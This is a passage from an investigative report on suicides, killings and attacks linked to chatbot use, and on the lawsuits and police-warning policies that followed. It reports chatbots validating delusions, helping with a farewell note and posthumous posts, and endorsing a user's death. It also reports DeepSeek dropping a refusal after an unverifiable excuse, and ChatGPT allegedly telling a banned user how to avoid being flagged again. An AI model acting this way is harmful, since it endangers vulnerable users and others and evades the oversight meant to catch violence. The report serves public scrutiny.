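Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in the autumn of 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT turned *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book he had loved as a child, into a lullaby about his death. He was already seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist, the kind of help a crisis referral is meant to lead to. A poem about death is an ordinary request, and whether it is dangerous to write one depends on who is asking and why. Chai and Character.AI face the same problem with tragic stories.

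The parents of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, found her chats with ChatGPT five months after her death. They have not sued. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about the chats in The New York Times in August 2025. Sophie had set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry. When she told it she was planning to kill herself, it urged her to reach out to someone and recommended professional support. She hid her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist, but told her parents about them roughly two months before she died.

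Much of Harry's advice was sensible, but Sophie also asked ChatGPT to help with her farewell note, and it did. Reiley argues that ChatGPT made it easier for Sophie to hide how bad things were, because she could confide in something that would never tell anyone. She does not say that it killed her daughter. A human therapist who heard the same things might have had to act. Of the eight cases, Sophie's is the best evidence that a chatbot can give a good deal of appropriate advice and still leave a person without effective help.

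### Alice Carrier

Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for help with computer and gaming console problems. She died in 2025, aged 24. Her mother, Kristie, sued in San Francisco in June 2026. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same seven legal claims as the Raines' complaint.

The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out the mother's allegations. In 2024 her daughter, Alice, started asking ChatGPT about suicide methods and what to do about her suicidal thoughts. At first it told her to contact a crisis hotline or emergency services. As OpenAI updated it to sound more human, Alice told it more about herself, and it answered like a friend or a therapist. It criticised her partner and encouraged her to keep chatting.

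Later she told ChatGPT that she had attempted suicide, and it again suggested a hotline. She said that hotlines didn't help. ChatGPT allegedly agreed with her, which undermined its own referral, and at one point told her that maybe this was "just the end". Her objection had some basis, since some people do find hotlines useless. A better reply could have accepted it and asked who else she might call.

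Kristie Carrier says her daughter mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review or ended them. She wants a court to make the company end conversations about self-harm automatically. That would have prevented the worst replies in several of these cases. It might also have stopped ChatGPT from telling Alice to call emergency services and urging Sophie Rottenberg to tell someone. Some people who were cut off would turn to a friend or relative, but others might turn to nobody, and the cases don't show which would be more common.

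OpenAI called Alice's death heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT she used is no longer available.

### Mathias Habib

Mathias, the 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. Tech Justice Law describes him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His family's suit, filed on 14 October, is expected to join the coordinated cases, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

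The other families describe a person in distress who turned to ChatGPT, whereas the Habibs allege that ChatGPT brought up bleak existential ideas unprompted and persuaded Mathias that life was suffering. It took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it made the deaths of ancient philosophers sound noble. On 22 April he asked it to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly complied.

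In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), his father, Charbel, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This is weak evidence, because eudaimonia is the Greek philosophers' term for a life well lived, and a homework session on Aristotle could easily contain it as often. But it does show that the subject preoccupied him, as does a line he wrote on the back of a painting: "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN."

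ChatGPT's reply to his question in March would be much better evidence. The published summaries list what ChatGPT failed to do, but they don't include its answer or show whether it mentioned a hotline. The order of the earlier messages is just as important. If ChatGPT brought up the idea that death is freedom before he had shown any sign of despair, this would be the strongest case yet that a chatbot can start a suicidal crisis as well as worsen one. If he was already unhappy and hid it, as teenagers often do, his death would look more like Adam Raine's.

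By then OpenAI had parental controls, which it announced in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. They let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert in some cases of acute distress. But parents will only set these up if they see a reason to, and Charbel Habib says the family felt their son was "totally safe".

### The cases side by side

| Person | Age | Length of use | Known prior risk | Crisis referrals | What OpenAI disputes |
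|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Seven months (family) or about nine (OpenAI) | Suicidal thoughts since about 11 | 74 warnings (Washington Post); over 100 directions to help (OpenAI) | That ChatGPT caused his death; that the quoted chats are representative |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Over a year | Unclear; family blames ChatGPT for his illness | Hotline number late in the last conversation | Liability in general |
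| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Unclear | Depression, which worsened during use | None in the exchange his family cites | Liability in general |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Months | Anxiety and suicidal thoughts | Unclear; alleged false promise of intervention | Liability in general |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | Over a year | In treatment | One, by his mother's account | Liability in general |
| Sophie Rottenberg | 29 | Months | In therapy; hid suicidal thoughts | Repeated | No lawsuit |
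| Alice Carrier | 24 | About two years | Suicidal thoughts from 2024 or earlier; an attempt | Several, later undercut | Liability in general |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | About three years; philosophical talks over three months | None, by his family's account | Unclear | Liability in general |

"Liability in general" means that OpenAI contests the coordinated suits as a group, partly by arguing that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, but has said little in public about that person's chats. Its detailed reply to the Raines added information, including the number of referrals. Similar replies in the other cases might change some of these entries.

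### Which versions of ChatGPT were involved

The lawsuits over the deaths of Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking and Gordon all concern GPT-4o. Gordon died after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but the company had brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The version Carrier used has not been publicly identified, but her mother describes a shift to more human-sounding replies, which would fit GPT-4o. Rottenberg died six months before GPT-5 came out.

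Habib is the likely exception, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and his conversations in late March and April were almost certainly with a later model. In its announcement, Tech Justice Law still describes the coordinated litigation his case is due to join as concerning GPT-4o's design. If his chats show what the family alleges, replacing GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

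Most of these cases involve GPT-4o, but that doesn't prove it was more dangerous than later models. It was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, and the lawyers built their first group of cases around it. Lawsuits also lag behind deaths. The Raines sued after four months and the Habibs after six, while Kristie Carrier sued the year after her daughter died. Families of people who died while using the newest models may not have found the chats yet.

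## What happened where a user's delusions ended in death?

Many of the people who confided in ChatGPT before their suicides knew they were unwell and told it so. The people in this section had instead come to believe things that weren't true, such as that a printer was spying on them, that a wife was turning into a machine, or that they were Jesus Christ. In most of these cases, there is some record of a chatbot agreeing with the delusion.

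A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and that others of the same culture or religion don't share. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. It occurs in schizophrenia and sometimes in mania, the phase of bipolar disorder in which people sleep little and may feel they have a special mission.

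Reality testing means checking a belief against the world, and people do much of it by talking to one another. Someone who suspects that a neighbour is watching them might tell a friend, who can express doubt, suggest a more ordinary explanation or, if worried, call a doctor. Delusions resist argument, but many begin as suspicions that the person half doubts, and disagreement is most likely to help at that stage.

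A chatbot has only the user's messages to go on. It can't check whether a neighbour is watching the user, so its agreement adds no evidence, but to the user it can feel like a second opinion, and it is available at any hour. Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, had treated 12 patients in a year who were hospitalised in emergencies involving AI use. "Psychosis thrives when reality stops pushing back," he said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025). Researchers who study such exchanges in chat logs use the term "delusional spirals" for long conversations in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief.

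### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself at the house they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) dates the deaths to 3 August 2025, two days before police found the bodies.

He had been unstable for years. He had worked for Netscape and Yahoo. After a divorce in 2018 he moved in with his mother, and police reports from then on describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts. He had been out of work since 2021. According to a 2023 fundraising page cited in CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, he needed surgery for jaw cancer. Adams told friends she wanted him to move out.

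Soelberg began posting about chatbots in October 2024. That December he told Mike Schmitt, a childhood friend who had been trying to get him help, that he had a connection to the divine. When Schmitt said he couldn't buy into that, Soelberg ended the friendship. Soelberg's posted chats became markedly more delusional in May 2025, so he had at least one grandiose belief months before the worst of them. He may already have been discussing it with ChatGPT when he told Schmitt.

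Some of the ideas about his mother came from him, and others came from ChatGPT. He told ChatGPT that she and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's air vents. It replied that it believed him, and that his mother's involvement would make the betrayal worse. In another chat, he asked it to scan a Chinese restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it claimed to find symbols representing his mother and a demon.

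Soelberg suspected a printer because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him to unplug it, move it to another room and record how his mother, Adams, reacted. It said that if she lost her temper at once, she was protecting something, knowingly or not. Adams was angry when he shut the printer off, and ChatGPT called her response "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset." In what looked like reality testing, ChatGPT counted an ordinary reaction as evidence against her.

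Soelberg also asked more than once whether he was imagining things. He asked ChatGPT to assess his mental state because he wanted an objective third party, and it produced a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion near zero. In July he became suspicious of the packaging on a bottle of vodka and asked if he was crazy. ChatGPT told him that he wasn't and that this looked like an attempt to kill him. By then he no longer heard disagreement from Schmitt, and he seems to have been looking for it elsewhere. These chats took place after OpenAI had made some changes meant to reduce sycophancy.

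Nearly everything public about the conversations comes from videos that Soelberg posted of himself scrolling through them. He is unlikely to have posted replies he disliked, so any in which ChatGPT disagreed with him may be missing. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself. Adams's estate, which sued in December 2025, says OpenAI has refused to produce the complete logs, citing confidentiality. Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions* quotes the estate as calling this "a pattern and practice of concealment", but the refusal could also reflect ordinary legal caution. The missing messages might show whether Soelberg ever told ChatGPT what he intended.

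The estate also alleges that the chatbot never suggested he see a mental health professional, while OpenAI said the chatbot had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. The Wall Street Journal found that, in the public chats, the chatbot suggested contacting emergency services about his claim that he had been poisoned. A call might have put him in touch with someone who noticed how ill he was, but the advice treated the poisoning as real.

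Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court, and a judge let the case continue in April 2026. In its complaint, quoted in Hagens Berman's *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, the estate says that ChatGPT built a delusional world he was "more than ready to believe". That is a fair description of the public chats, and in making it the estate concedes that he was already vulnerable.

### The killing in Readfield, Maine

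In February 2025 Samuel Whittemore, 34, killed his wife, Margaux, 32, and attacked his mother at his parents' home in Readfield. That October Judge Michaela Murphy ruled him not criminally responsible and ordered the state to hold him in a psychiatric hospital. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that Margaux's family, some of whom had come from France for the hearing, wanted him sent to prison.

Melissa Jankowski, a psychologist with Maine's State Forensic Service, testified that Whittemore had bipolar disorder with psychotic features and was in a manic episode at the time. Nobody had diagnosed him with a mental illness before. He told her he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day, talking to it like a companion and getting replies that he was smart, special and doing OK. She thought work stress and his focus on AI had contributed to his instability. A defence expert testified that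 Whittemore believed that robots were taking over the world and that Margaux had become part machine.

Jankowski testified under oath as a state expert and had no stake in a lawsuit against OpenAI, so her testimony is unusually good evidence about Whittemore's illness. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because she was relaying what he had told her and no chats have been published. Whether it was harmful to reassure him that he was doing OK depends on whether he had just described his wife as a machine or, say, a bad week at work. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491* (2026) notes that the reporting doesn't establish any direct instruction to violence. The 14 hours a day are also hard to interpret, since people in a manic episode can become absorbed in almost anything.

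### Alex Taylor and Joe Ceccanti

Taylor, a 35-year-old from Port St. Lucie, Florida, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that he had previously used ChatGPT without problems. Taylor's father, Kent, told WPTV that his son was using AI to write a novel about corporations that take over the world through AI, and that he wanted to create a bot to mimic the human soul. Taylor called the chatbot he talked to Juliet, and filled notebooks with their messages.

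Taylor came to believe that Juliet was conscious and that OpenAI had killed her. When he talked of revenge, ChatGPT told him that he should want blood and was "not wrong". His father, Kent, told him the AI was "just an echo chamber", and Taylor hit him. Kent called the emergency services, then called again to warn them that his son meant to make the police kill him. According to the lifestyle website Suggest, while Taylor waited outside, he told ChatGPT that he was dying that day, and it responded with crisis resources. Police shot him on 25 April 2025 as he ran at them with a knife.

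By then a hotline number was of little use. ChatGPT should have disagreed when Taylor first said that a company had murdered someone who didn't exist. His father did disagree, but Taylor had already spent a long time with a story in which his anger was justified. His death also depended on how the police responded, which makes ChatGPT's part in it harder to isolate.

Ceccanti, 48, worked at a shelter in Oregon. He first used ChatGPT to plan a building project at home and low-cost housing for his community. Futurism reports that he later began discussing philosophy and spirituality with it, and that his wife, Kate Fox, says he had no history of psychotic illness. She says he eventually spent 12 hours a day on ChatGPT and that his conversations totaled 55,000 pages.

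He stopped using ChatGPT twice. The first time, he unplugged his computer, and on the third day a neighbour found him behaving strangely in the yard. Fox and a friend came home to find him enraged and, the friend said, unable to recognise that he wasn't himself. After a stay in hospital, he moved in with a friend, went back to ChatGPT and gave up therapy. About a month later he stopped again, and he died within days, in August 2025. In his last days he told people he could feel a painful electricity in the air. Witnesses said that just before his death he smiled and called out that he was great, which makes it hard to know whether he meant to die.

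Tech Justice Law, which brought the family's lawsuit, calls his breakdown a foreseeable result of releasing a product without enough testing. Both crises came shortly after he stopped using ChatGPT, which is hard to explain if the chats alone kept him ill. The beliefs may have outlasted the conversations, or losing a constant companion may have been a shock in itself. He may also have been relapsing already and stopped because he sensed it.

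### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

At least one of these cases involves Google's Gemini rather than ChatGPT. Gavalas, 36, started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, travel plans and help with writing, according to his father's lawsuit as reported by Fortune (2026). He killed himself on 2 October. If the lawsuit is accurate, he went from ordinary use to a fatal delusion in about two months.

Gavalas's father, Joel, alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife while federal agents hunted him, and that this led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. The attempt failed. In one of their last exchanges, quoted by Court Watch, Gavalas wrote that he was ready, and Gemini described the end of his life as the beginning of their life together and told him, "I agree with it completely."

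Google said in a motion to dismiss that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times, including in one of their final conversations. It also said that Gemini once tried to end a conversation out of concern for his safety, and that he replied that it had misunderstood him. This is a defence against the claim that Gemini ignored the danger, but it also means that the software had detected a risk, which makes its responses after he dismissed the concern very important. His family's lawyer told Fortune (2026) that it wasn't clear whether Google's human reviewers ever saw the most alarming chats.

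The alleged plan near the airport sets this case apart. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas where to go and what to do there, whereas in the public Soelberg chats, ChatGPT mostly interpreted events for him. If the complete log supports this, it would be much harder to argue that Gemini merely reflected what Gavalas already believed.

### Michael Lines

Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and sued OpenAI over it in mid-2026. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes dated messages from the weeks before the attempt. His lawyers chose the messages, but unlike most of the other users, Lines can be questioned about what he believed and why.

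A beating in 2013 left him with a brain injury, and doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in 2024. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for recipes, weightlifting and career advice, and later told it about his diagnosis and medication. Around the start of 2025 he began asking it about scripture, although he wasn't religious. On 10 February he became manic on a flight to Chicago and got into an altercation with airline staff, and the plane diverted to Denver.

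On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was the son of man but couldn't really bring himself to believe it. ChatGPT suggested he had a "spiritual calling" and compared his isolation to Jesus's time in the wilderness. He said he was worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion". A clinician would have treated that worry as a hopeful sign, but ChatGPT treated it as further proof of his calling, answering that Moses and John the Baptist had doubted too and that doubt was part of the journey.

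When Lines said American Express had recorded his call, ChatGPT correctly told him that financial companies do this routinely. But it then asked whether institutions might be reacting to "something divine" in him and told him to watch for patterns, which a manic person is likely to find.

Later that month the chatbot spoke as Jesus and promised to appear in person. On 22 March Lines wrote that this was false and was manipulation by GPT. The chatbot replied, as proof, that it had once seen him carve a word. The next day it told him he wasn't delusional, "not even a little". When he wrote that he wanted to come home, it replied, "Then come." Sewell Setzer's Daenerys character had given a similar reply to a similar message.

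On the day of the attempt, 28 March, he asked for help and then asked to leave in a way that would stop people missing him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT responded that his absence would "shift nothing but the surface". He phrased some of his messages as requests to leave a timeline or go offline, but they could easily be read as suicidal, and ChatGPT had information about his diagnosis. Someone asked for a welfare check, and paramedics found him unconscious. He spent almost two weeks in hospital.

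Lines was back on ChatGPT by 3 April, when he told it that his attempt to go offline had failed. It asked whether he wanted to "go dark for real this time". He kept using it almost daily until he recovered with medical help. His recovery during continued use suggests that treatment mattered more than the chats by that stage, although Tech Justice Law calls the chats a barrier to recovery. Lines himself makes the fairly modest claim that the AI "exacerbated" his episode (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*).

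### Do the cases follow a sequence?

These cases can be read as following one pattern, but the records support some of its steps much better than others. In this pattern, a vulnerable person starts using a chatbot heavily and builds a private story with it. Other people drop away, and then a message, or a duty the story has created, leads the person to act.

| User | Earlier vulnerability | Heavy use | Shared story | Loss of other contacts | Instruction or felt duty to act |
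|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soelberg | Police reports from 2018 | His own videos | Public chats | One friend dropped, by the friend's account | Not in the public chats |
| Whittemore | Diagnosed only after the killing | His account to a psychologist | Inferred; no chats published | Not reported | Not reported |
| Taylor | Two diagnoses | Notebooks of messages | Transcripts | Inferred; his father was with him that day | Revenge encouraged; nothing reported about provoking police |
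| Ceccanti | None, by his wife's account | His wife's account | His wife's account | Unclear | Not reported |
| Gavalas | Unclear | Alleged | Alleged, with some messages quoted | Unclear | Alleged |
| Lines | Diagnosed in 2024 | Alleged | Chats quoted in the complaint | Alleged | Chats quoted in the complaint |

The shared story is the best-documented step, because chat logs record it directly. The loss of other contacts has the weakest evidence. Several of these people lived with relatives or saw them often, and Taylor's father and Soelberg's friend both told them plainly that they were wrong. They seem instead to have lost trust in those people's judgement, which is harder to document than a lack of contact. An instruction to act appears in only some of the records, and the missing Soelberg logs could change this finding in his case.

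The order of the steps is also uncertain. Mania and psychosis can cause sleeplessness, obsessive activity and withdrawal from friends, so heavy use and isolation may be symptoms of an illness that had already begun. Lines's flight came after he had begun asking ChatGPT about religion but before he told it he was the son of man. Nobody knows how many other people went through the first three or four steps and then slept, saw a doctor or lost interest.

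### Is "AI psychosis" a new illness?

"AI psychosis" is a label from the press and social media, not a diagnosis. Clinicians disagree about what, if anything, it describes. A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might trigger or worsen an illness the person was already prone to. Or it might only affect the content of delusions the person would have had anyway.

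The best evidence that chatbots are a new cause of delusions would be a user with no earlier illness and no other explanation for the delusions. Ceccanti might be one, but his wife can report only that he had never been psychotic before, and this could have been the first episode of a psychotic illness. Whittemore had no earlier diagnosis either, but Jankowski concluded that he had a severe, lifelong condition.

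Joe Pierre, the psychiatrist who surveyed the lawsuits for Psychiatric Times, and three colleagues described a more carefully observed case in *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025). A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she was in touch with her dead brother through a chatbot, and her chat logs showed it encouraging the belief. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after she had stopped taking it, restarted the stimulant and continued her long chatbot sessions. The case shows that a first psychosis can appear during heavy chatbot use, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot, the stimulant or the lack of sleep brought it on.

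Chatbots can do more than supply new material for delusions. Unlike a radio, ChatGPT could answer Soelberg, and it told him that his delusions were true and added details of its own. Delusions about technology do have a long history. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described a patient who believed that a gang was controlling his mind with a machine called the Air Loom. Later patients have blamed radio, television and the internet, and Whittemore's fear of robots would fit this pattern. Sakata, who looked at Soelberg's posts for The Wall Street Journal, found their themes of persecution and messianic purpose "par for the course" for psychosis.

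In most of these cases, the chatbot seems most likely to have triggered or worsened an existing vulnerability. This explanation fits Jankowski's testimony and Lines's account of himself, and it doesn't require the chatbot to be the only cause. Only studies of patient records or similar data could show how often this happens.

Even if a chatbot supplied only the content of a paranoid delusion, that could matter a great deal in a killing, because the content includes who the enemy is. Soelberg might have become just as ill without ChatGPT, but he might not have been told that his mother's anger about a printer was evidence against her.

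## What happened where attackers consulted a chatbot, and when should a company warn the police?

The attackers and suspects in this section asked a chatbot practical questions about violence or described violent fantasies to it beforehand, unlike Soelberg in his public chats. The company's actions therefore matter as much as the chatbot's replies, because its software could scan the messages, and sometimes its staff could read them, while there was still time to tell someone.

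### Four attacks

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, set off an explosion in a vehicle outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He had shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives and firearms, but did not describe the chatbot as encouraging him. A search engine would probably have worked too, though more slowly.

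The record is fuller for the Florida State University shooting of April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Court documents contain more than 270 messages between ChatGPT and the accused, Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. He reportedly asked about weapons and timing, and got a practical answer shortly before the shooting began. OpenAI says ChatGPT merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). That may be true of each answer taken alone, but a person who heard the same questions in that order would have begun to worry.

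In Prestatyn, Wales, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts killed his mother, Angela Shellis, in October 2025. He had asked a chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek to compare weapons. It refused, then answered after he gave an innocent reason for asking. The answer can't have told him much that he couldn't have worked out alone. The reversal is more revealing, because the chatbot dropped a safety refusal in response to a claim it couldn't check.

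In August 2026 prosecutors charged a Massachusetts teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. Authorities found that he had asked ChatGPT for ideas and fantasy stories about killing his family. The usual comparison with a search engine fails here because search engines don't write stories about the user's family on request. If the charges are right, the stories may have strengthened his wish to kill or only recorded it, and the published accounts don't show which.

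In the published accounts of these four attacks, the chatbot never proposes the violence, so the argument that the information was available elsewhere is a fairly strong answer to the claim that the chatbot made the attack possible. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody noticed, because a chatbot's context window, unlike a library book, contains the user's earlier questions, and the company can store and scan them.

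### Tumbler Ridge: the first account

The clearest example of a company being warned is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a summary of the victims' complaints by Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed them. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders declined, and OpenAI banned the account.

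OpenAI says it would have gone to the police only over "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by the website Seek Your Sounds. The complaints allege that its safety team had found a credible and specific threat to real people. Both accounts could be true, because a threat can be credible and specific without being imminent, and this attack was still eight months away. A rule that requires imminence will rarely lead to a warning early in the planning, when the police, a doctor or a relative would have the most time to act.

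On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

### The second account

Despite the ban, she had kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI disclosed only after the attack. The public did not learn what it contained until September 2026, when Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones described both accounts. Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

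According to Follman, the attacker told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account. It explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her messages and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got round the refusals and it then produced violent scenarios. The accounts also contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and graphic images of violence and self-harm. On the day of the attack, she asked about past school shootings.

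If this is accurate, ChatGPT both supplied information and received ample signs of what she was thinking about. Whether it encouraged her is less clear. The victims' families allege that it never challenged her or directed her to real-world help, according to OPB's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), but that is an allegation of omission rather than encouragement. The account also calls for caution because the magazine did not disclose where its material came from, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The company has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, so others may be able to check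 his description.

The second account also shows the weakness of banning a user without making a referral. Van Rootselaar could tell from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, but the company had not alerted anyone who could visit her. After the ban, OpenAI may also have lost track of her if its systems did not connect the new account with the old one.

### What Canada did, and what OpenAI changed

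OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police, after the shooting. British Columbia's government says the company met with provincial officials the day after the attack, in a previously arranged meeting, and did not mention the account. According to Seek Your Sounds, the province says OpenAI asked it for an RCMP contact the day after the meeting. If so, the company seems to have had no established contact with the Canadian police, and if it had decided to call them in June 2025, it would first have had to find out whom to call.

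Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, found the meeting disappointing and warned that the government would impose changes if the company did not make them. By 26 February OpenAI had said that it had changed its rules and would have sent the content to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also said it had improved its detection of people who return after a ban. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was deeply sorry that the company hadn't alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

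Outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI's rule changed. In June 2026, The Daily Record (2026) still quoted OpenAI as saying it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with experts helping to assess borderline cases. That is close to the wording OpenAI was using when it decided not to give Van Rootselaar's name to the police. The change may be mainly in how reviewers apply the rule. OpenAI has said it would now refer her first account, which suggests that reviewers read "imminent" more loosely than before.

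The federal government introduced Bill C-34 that same month. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step whose effect would depend on the details. The main detail for police warnings is the threshold that triggers them. After the Mother Jones report, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or something new, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

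The first seven lawsuits, filed in April, accuse OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting the shooting, and supplying a defective product. On 2 September, people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more. These suits accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

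Later that month British Columbia itself sued in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province claims that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call would have given officers a name eight months before the attack, but whether they could have prevented it would have depended on facts outside the chats, such as the shooter's access to guns and what she told officers when they arrived.

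### Oregon's suit

Oregon cited the shooting in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 17 November 2026, alleging that weak age checks and parental controls contributed to it, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) also links ChatGPT more generally to violence by children. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said in OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) that the suit arose from events elsewhere, not from an incident in Oregon.

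For Tumbler Ridge, this complaint is weaker than the one about the police. OpenAI had no parental controls when it banned the first account in June 2025, and Van Rootselaar was an adult by the time of the attack. Oregon could argue that the controls should have existed sooner. But when OpenAI introduced them, linking an account to a parent's was optional, and a teenager hiding violent fantasies has good reason not to link theirs.

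### The stalker's account

In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers allegedly saw the danger and were overruled by their superiors. In a California stalking case, the reviewer allegedly missed the danger. Nobody has died in the stalking case, so it falls outside this report's definition, but it shows how the same review process can fail at a different point.

A woman suing as Jane Doe says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her. She says it produced false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues, and encouraged him to send her death threats. The complaint, as described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), alleges that an automated system shut down his account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day a member of the safety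 team decided the suspension was a mistake and restored the account, although the chats allegedly named people he was targeting. Doe says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and the company did nothing.

Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was found incompetent to stand trial and later left a mental health facility because of what the suit calls a procedural failure by the state. OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's notice, unless nobody connected the notice to the situation.

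Doe sued the following day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May. A temporary order keeps things as they are while a court considers the dispute, and it is not a finding that ChatGPT caused anything. This one required little of OpenAI, which had already blocked the account. Kahn also ordered the company to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs within four days. In less than a week, she had won access to the kind of record that British Columbia says OpenAI refused to give it.

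### From an alarm to a telephone call

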